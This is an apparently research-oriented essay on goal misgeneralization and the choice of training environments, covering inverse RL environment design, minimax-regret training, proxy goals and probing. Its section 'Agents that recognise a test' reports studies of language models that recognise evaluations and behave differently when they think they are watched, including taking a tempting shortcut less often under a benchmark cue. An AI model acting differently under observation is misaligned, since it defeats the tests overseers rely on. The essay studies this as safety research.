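An observer doesn't always need to know the complete reward function. If two candidate reward functions lead to equally good behaviour in every available environment, there is no practical reason to distinguish them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses this idea to choose environments. The observer has a probability distribution over reward functions. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected regret, which is the average shortfall from the best policy for each possible reward function. It then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment where this smallest expected regret is largest.

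Suppose the observer thinks the expert is equally likely to want the cheese or the corner, and reaching the desired one is worth 1. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy achieves both goals and the regret is zero. If the two are far apart and there is time to reach only one, every policy has an expected regret of at least ½, so the rule selects this maze. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy can earn anything there, so the rule never ranks it above another maze. Once the largest regret over all available environments is zero, optimising the average of the remaining reward functions gives optimal behaviour in every one of those environments.

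Kleine Buening and colleagues turned the criterion into two algorithms. The first, for small problems, samples reward functions from a Bayesian posterior, chooses an environment by the regret rule, and updates the posterior after observing the expert there. The second, for large or continuous problems, extends an existing method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a trained policy. The algorithm fits one reward function to all environments, plus a correction for each environment of the form γh(s′) − h(s), the same form as the part of the reward that Cao and colleagues found a single environment can't determine. It also estimates a separate reward function from each environment seen so far, uses these estimates in place of a posterior, and picks the next environment where the joint estimate does worst when judged by them.

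The first algorithm was tested on a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, which the expert avoided. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Demonstrations in a fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in three random mazes also left some goals undiscovered, and those in random layouts that were impossible to solve were wasted.

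The second test used a continuous maze and three simulated robots with altered gravity or body features. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The methods that used several environments could pick five of 20 (ten for the maze), always starting with the standard version. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on the inferred rewards in ten unseen environments. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the expert's performance.

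| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Standard environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Direct copying of the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments instead of one clearly helped on Hopper, however they were chosen. On the maze, random choice scored about the same as the standard environment alone, and only choice by regret did clearly better. But the evidence that choice by regret beats random choice is weak. Choice by regret scored higher on the maze and Swimmer but lower on the other two tasks, and all four differences were less than twice their standard errors. Random choice is also a stronger method here than in the lava maze, because it covers a quarter or half of a short list of solvable environments. On Swimmer,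 copying the expert's actions beat every method that inferred a reward.

The regret rule also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the algorithm has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. That may be acceptable when demonstrations take up an expert's time, but less so when an agent in training can easily try thousands of levels.

### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

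Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training problem in which the designer already has the right reward function and trains an agent on it. The danger is that a policy pursuing a proxy goal instead scores almost as well. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than C. The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently, because what matters is whether a level ever penalises pursuing the proxy.

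A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. Total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. No real training run finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

Their first theorem is that if α is at most ε, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward there. To prove it, they take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

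For instance, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a corner-seeking mouse is within one percentage point of the best average reward. If every level in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same mouse loses more than half of the available reward. The theorem shows only that training may end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem does not model.

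In the two-feature example, too, the evidence against the proxy was proportional to α, since the smallest eigenvalue was 2α. Increasing the share of distinguishing levels would solve the problem, but the designer has to know which levels those are. This is easy in the maze, because nearly every level distinguishes the intended objective from the proxy when the cheese is placed at random. It is much harder when the designer hasn't thought of the proxy.

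### Why worst-case regret does not

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse an alternative, minimax-regret training, that doesn't require knowing the proxy. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable reward there minus the reward the policy gets. For each policy, a hypothetical adversary picks the mixture of levels with the highest average regret. The goal is to find the policy for which this highest average regret is smallest.

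By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true reward under every deployment mixture of the available levels. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can behave optimally in each one and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level. This excludes any policy that loses more than C in some level, provided ε is at most C, however rare that level was in training. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best under every mixture is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

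Target-agnostic task selection also protects against the worst case, but it uses a fixed allocation and requires an estimate of the features. The adversary chooses environments based on what the current policy does badly, so nobody has to list the features or possible proxies in advance.

An adversary that selects training environments must measure regret, not just low reward. If it sought only low reward, it could pick mazes in which the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores zero there, so the training objective would give no incentive to improve the policy anywhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst-case reward can lead to goal misgeneralization for this reason. DoReMi subtracts a reference model's loss for a similar reason.

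The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the mouse must commit to a left or right passage without knowing which one holds the cheese. If the adversary chooses the two versions equally often, every policy has an average regret of at least ½. A policy with a regret of 0.4 in some other, fully visible level could still be optimal by the minimax criterion, because improving it there wouldn't reduce the worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined criterion, which goes on to reduce regret in the remaining levels, could address this.

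### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three randomly generated mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. They judged each trained agent by its reward on distinguishing levels. The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws levels directly from the training mixture. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels agents trained with this baseline needed to learn the right goal.

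| Environment | Proxy goal | Common levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse uses up keys to open chests. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but when there are ten keys and three chests, an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

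Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on the common levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones. Their high proxy scores show that they were still competent, so the distinguishing levels were not simply too hard for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the effect of much longer training only for the dish environment, where it helped only slightly.

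They compared this baseline with two methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret for the agent to train on. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments these edits could not turn a common level into a distinguishing one, so both methods could find distinguishing levels only by sampling.

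In most cases, as the theory predicts, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the mixture. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

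Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exact regret only because they had an algorithm that solves these mazes, which let them compute the best achievable reward. Most tasks have no such algorithm, so the researchers also tested a practical estimate, which is the highest reward any attempt has earned on a level minus the current average. If no attempt has gone well, this estimate is close to zero even when the true regret is large.

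That happened in the keys-and-chests environment. With only three chests in a distinguishing level, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so it appeared to have nothing left to learn from the levels it most needed. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the estimated regret. Wrong estimates also affected ACCEL more than prioritised replay, apparently because ACCEL could edit levels and so had more ways to act on them.

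In keys and chests, the more flexible adversary was the worse one until it had accurate regret values. This complicates Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument for the long-term value of their approach. They expect more capable AI systems to make more capable adversaries, so protection against goal misgeneralization should improve as the danger grows. But greater capability will help only if it also improves the estimates of what the agent could have achieved.

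Both methods also fail if the mixture contains no distinguishing levels and the edits can't create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could separate the two goals, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The level generator must therefore be able to produce distinguishing levels, though the designer doesn't have to identify them.

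The reward function must also be correct in those levels. Designers usually check it on common situations, so its mistakes are likely to be in rare ones, and an adversary that selects levels for high regret would train the agent most on those. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan that searches for edge-case environments where the current reward function might fail and shows them to the designer so that the designer can revise it.

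## Where the comparison between tasks and environments fails

The information matrix measures coverage for both source tasks and training environments. The selection algorithms and their guarantees rely on other assumptions, most of which fail when the unknown is an objective. Some of these failures are much easier to repair than others.

### Selecting for the expected target can discard the evidence

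In the two-feature maze, a successful mouse produces the feature vector (1, 1) in common levels and (1, −1) in distinguishing ones. Suppose the designer expects only common levels in deployment and wants to predict the reward there as precisely as possible, so the target is (1, 1). These vectors and their negatives are the corners of a square, and the ray from the origin towards the target leaves the square at (1, 1). By Elfving's theorem, the best design takes all N samples from common levels.

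The predicted reward in those levels then has a variance of σ²/N, the lowest possible. But these samples can't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", no matter how many there are.

If the designer instead draws a fraction α of the N samples from distinguishing levels, the variance is σ²/((1 − α)N) for a common level and σ²/(αN) for a distinguishing one. The table gives both in multiples of σ²/N.

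| Share of distinguishing levels | Variance in common levels | Variance in distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit |
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 10 |
| 50% (target-agnostic) | 2 | 2 |

A sampling floor of 10% therefore requires only 11% more samples for the same precision in common levels, while the target-agnostic design requires twice as many. Even a small floor can separate these two goals, because they predict rewards of 1 and −1 in a distinguishing level. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, sixteen samples from that level put the two predictions eight standard errors apart.

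If the designer knows that 1% of deployment levels will be distinguishing, minimising the average variance over deployment would put 9% of the samples on them. Minimising the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹A, the criterion of Chen, Huang and colleagues, would put only 1% there. Their algorithm might even drop a direction this rare as too weak to estimate.

However, the exploration stage ensures a minimum number of samples from distinguishing levels, because half of its roughly ε^(−4/3) samples come from them. The target-aware stage takes about ε^(−2) samples. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of ε = 0.01 gives 232 samples from distinguishing levels, or 2.2% of the total across both stages. At ε = 0.001, there are 5,000 such samples, but they make up only 0.5% of the total.

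How well an observer can estimate the reward weights depends on the number of distinguishing samples, which grows as data accumulates. An agent trained on average reward instead needs them to be a large enough share of the total, about 10% in the corner maze. Its designer should therefore set the floor as a fixed share of the levels.

Target-aware selection does no harm if designers forecast deployment correctly, since two goals that agree in every level the agent meets are equally good. In representation learning, the same argument justifies ignoring directions that the target task doesn't need. The argument is weaker for objectives, because goal misgeneralization is mainly a concern in situations that designers did not expect.

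### The right features with the wrong objective

The guarantees for representation learning bound the error after fitting a new head to target data, but a deployed agent usually keeps the head it had at the end of training. So the mouse's network could represent both the cheese and the corner perfectly, and the mouse could still go to the corner instead of the cheese.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the Object suite of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, each of ten scenes contains six objects, one of which is the usual target. When the instruction asked for another object, the policies went for the usual one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

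On real robots, one of the policies picked up the usual object in 74.2% of trials and the requested object in 5.8%. For another, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. The requested objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulation they had also appeared in the training data.

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. In both policies they probed, the classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly. However, the probes read activations at the words of the instruction, which name the object, so this result shows only that the network had not lost the name. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had made these activations group more by scene and less by requested object, but they do not claim that this caused the failure.

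Another of their tests shows the effect of the training environments more clearly. They replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often the policy still completed the original task. In the Object suite, the scene usually reveals the task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks use the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The table gives success rates in per cent.

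| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, random sentence | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 12.0 |

With a random sentence as the instruction, the policies succeeded in the Goal suite about as often as if they had guessed among ten tasks. They clearly can use the instruction to choose a task, and they do when the scene doesn't determine the task. This supports distinguishing environments, even though having the relevant information in the network was not enough.

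*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six small language models on messages from people sharing something they made. An opening clause shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism, and the final message is the same either way. A probe identified the sender's wish with 100% accuracy in all six models, even for phrasings it had not seen, while a classifier based on word counts did no better than chance. But three of the models gave unsolicited feedback so often that they respected a wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time.

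Kwon then added a fixed vector to these three models' activations while they wrote their replies. This raised the rate to 85–98%, so the models could act on the wish without a change to the prompt. The other three models already respected the wish 82–93% of the time. The intervention is more direct evidence than a probe, but Kwon had to search for a layer where it worked, and the simplest method of finding a direction failed at the best layer for probing. Offering feedback is also more of a habit than a goal.

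Training can favour a proxy simply because the network learns it sooner. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a classifier with a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious one, which only tends to accompany it. Early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster if

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If p is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, then p = 0.99 means that the spurious feature needs to be only 2% stronger than the core one to win. At p = 0.9 it has to be 25% stronger, and at p = 0.5 it never wins. The result concerns classification, but it suggests why a small share of distinguishing levels may do little to change what an agent learns first.

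If the features are good and only the head, which is the network's last layer, is wrong, a designer can refit the head. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied this remedy for image and text classifiers. One dataset contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Networks trained on such data tend to learn features of both the bird and the background, but the last layer relies too much on the background.

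One study varied the ratio of unusual to usual examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set used for refitting. Refitting clearly improved accuracy on the worst group only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

The same is true in the maze. If the designer refits the reward weights on common levels alone, the shortest least-squares solution is (½, ½), which predicts a reward of 0 in a distinguishing level. With enough distinguishing levels in the refitting data, the solution approaches the correct (1, 0). Refitting therefore avoids retraining the whole network, but it still requires data that distinguish the goals.

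Inspecting the network may not replace those data. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but the classifiers failed. It concludes that many different weights can realise the same goal, so probing for it may be hopeless. But multiplying a linear network's layers together gives the function it computes, which should have revealed the task, so the choice of probe may explain much of the failure.

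### Goals that nobody has named

Target-aware algorithms use samples from the target task to estimate how relevant each source task is. For objectives, the equivalent would be samples from situations in which a wrong goal does damage, and a designer often has none. The designer can still look for environments that distinguish the intended goal from a particular wrong one, but must think of that wrong goal first.

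Suppose that the cheese always lies on a yellow tile, and the tile is not on the designer's list of features. With an even split between common and distinguishing levels, the two-feature information matrix is the identity, so coverage looks perfect. With the tile as a third feature, the two kinds of level produce (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and the matrix per sample is

[1 0 1; 0 1 0; 1 0 1].

The matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, 0, −1), the difference between "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow tile". The smallest eigenvalue measures coverage only of the features the designer included.

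One answer is to look for the model's mistakes and leave the proxies unnamed. Hill and colleagues describe a method called automatic feature reweighting, which refits the last layer with a weight for each example. Apart from a correction for class sizes, the weight is proportional to

exp(−γp̂),

where p̂ is the probability the trained model gives to the correct answer and γ is a constant. Suppose γ = 4, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on usual examples but only 0.1 on the 1% of examples where the proxy misleads it. Each misleading example then gets 30 times the weight of a usual one, and together they make up 23% of the total weight instead of 1%. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is.

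Minimax-regret training doesn't need a named proxy either. But in the tile example, neither method could help until a level appeared with the cheese off the tile.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest other methods, such as work from 2024 on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. This collects target data when the need arises, but it depends on the agent noticing that something has changed. A maze with the cheese on an ordinary tile may look normal to a mouse that seeks yellow tiles.

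### Too many possible objectives

The theory of task selection assumes that the target is linear in k features, so k well-chosen tasks or environments can cover every possible target.

Real objectives need not be linear in a few known features. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation, and an objective can assign each one a value of good or bad, independently of the others. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible objectives. Testing 90 kinds still leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, objectives that match every test result but differ on the 10 untested kinds. If the objective were linear in ten known features, ten well-chosen tests would determine its values for all 100 kinds.

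Trained networks generalise in fairly regular ways, so most of the strange objectives among these 1,024 may never arise. But a designer who counts on this is relying on the network's tendencies, which the coverage theorems don't describe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one attempt to influence those tendencies by giving the agent its task in natural language. The robot results suggest that this will not work reliably if the training scenes let the agent ignore the words.

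Minimax regret does not assume linearity. But if the adversary can't use ten of the 100 kinds of situation, its guarantee doesn't cover the agent's behaviour in those ten.

Some of the missing situations are too dangerous to create. A factory robot may have learned to stop for people, or only for high-visibility vests. Distinguishing these goals requires an environment where a person without a vest stands in front of a moving machine. A designer would use a dummy or a simulator instead, which works well as long as the robot reacts to the substitute as it would to a person. That assumption is much less safe for a language model that can recognise a simulation.

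### Agents that recognise a test

Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the designer can draw independent samples from a fixed distribution in each environment. This assumption can fail when the samples are an agent's own behaviour because, unlike the force on a drone, that behaviour can depend on whether anyone is using it to train a model.

An agent might seek the cheese in levels it recognises as tests and the corner everywhere else. More test levels would increase apparent coverage but provide no information about behaviour outside tests. In terms of the matrix, "this is a test" is another feature, and if it equals 1 in every sample, its effect is indistinguishable from that of a constant.

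Language models can already recognise many tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked twelve models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each closed-source developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The benchmark measures only whether models can recognise tests, which is weak evidence of whether they would act on that recognition.

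*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could detect the ability in six open-weight models. In the one model family whose training stages could be compared, the ability was already present before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

Evidence about the effect on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that offers a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when a line added to the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

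*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that found a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of a coding tool. References to being in a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet the models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

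The models' success seemed to depend on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they identified it correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were matched only approximately, but the result suggests that a designer can't correct for test awareness just by discounting good behaviour.

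*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing statements of test awareness hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a 2025 study in which similar edits did change how often a model took covert actions.

Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

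Developers can make tests more realistic. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is working on this but admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect. Developers can also study records of real use, as OpenAI did, or deliberately vary the cues that suggest a test, as peralice did. If behaviour changes with the cue, training needs to cover that distinction. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests from other evidence.

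### Rare errors within a small average

Excess risk is an average over target inputs. If the average squared error is ε² and all the error falls on a fraction p of the inputs, the squared error on those inputs averages ε²/p. For example, an average of 0.01 can come from a squared error of 10 on one input in a thousand and no error on the rest.

The linear theory does make large errors rare in its own setting. With Gaussian inputs and a correct model, the error is a linear function of the input, so it is also Gaussian and exceeds four times its typical size on only about six inputs in 100,000. This guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong or when inputs in deployment differ from those in training.

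A classifier's average accuracy can hide its failure on a small group. If a two-way classifier guesses at random on a group that makes up 5% of examples and is right on the rest, its overall accuracy is 97.5%. Hill and colleagues therefore judge classifiers by their accuracy on the group where they do worst. This requires someone to define the groups, which are often unknown in advance or hard to label.

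A designer can know that two goals conflict without knowing how much harm the conflict will cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that, under a standard definition, a proxy reward is "hackable" if it ever ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. A proxy can be hackable in this sense whether training produces a good, bad or catastrophic policy. Definitions of goal misgeneralization often don't specify how low the true reward must be for the failure to count.

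Minimax regret accounts for rare levels, but it still averages regret over the randomness within each level. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy with a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected regret of only 0.01.

The scale of the rewards also creates a problem. Suppose a disaster should carry a penalty 1,000 times as large as an ordinary failure. If the penalty for a disaster is 1, the penalty for an ordinary failure is 0.001, and training to within 0.01 of the optimum would hardly discourage ordinary failures. If the designer compresses the scale so that ordinary failures matter, training discourages disasters less than it should. Choosing different environments cannot remove this trade-off, because it depends on the reward function and on how closely training approaches the optimum.

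### What a designer can still measure

Although the comparison fails in these ways, training environments still have to cover the distinctions that matter. Coverage alone doesn't guarantee that training produces the intended goal.

For rivals that the designer has already named, coverage is measurable. If two goals have reward weights θ and θ′, noisy rewards from n_e samples in each environment e give an expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true goal of

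Σ n_e((θ − θ′)·x_e)²/(2σ²).

If σ = 1 and 1% of 10,000 levels are distinguishing, this is 200 for the cheese and the corner. It is zero for the target-aware design that uses only common levels.

A designer who is training an agent can test this more directly by building a policy that pursues the named proxy and running it on the training mixture. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing and the policy loses half the reward in each, its average shortfall is 0.005. That is too small to rule out the proxy when training usually ends within 0.02 of the best average reward. The designer would need distinguishing levels to make up more than 4% of the mixture, or a training method that seeks them out.
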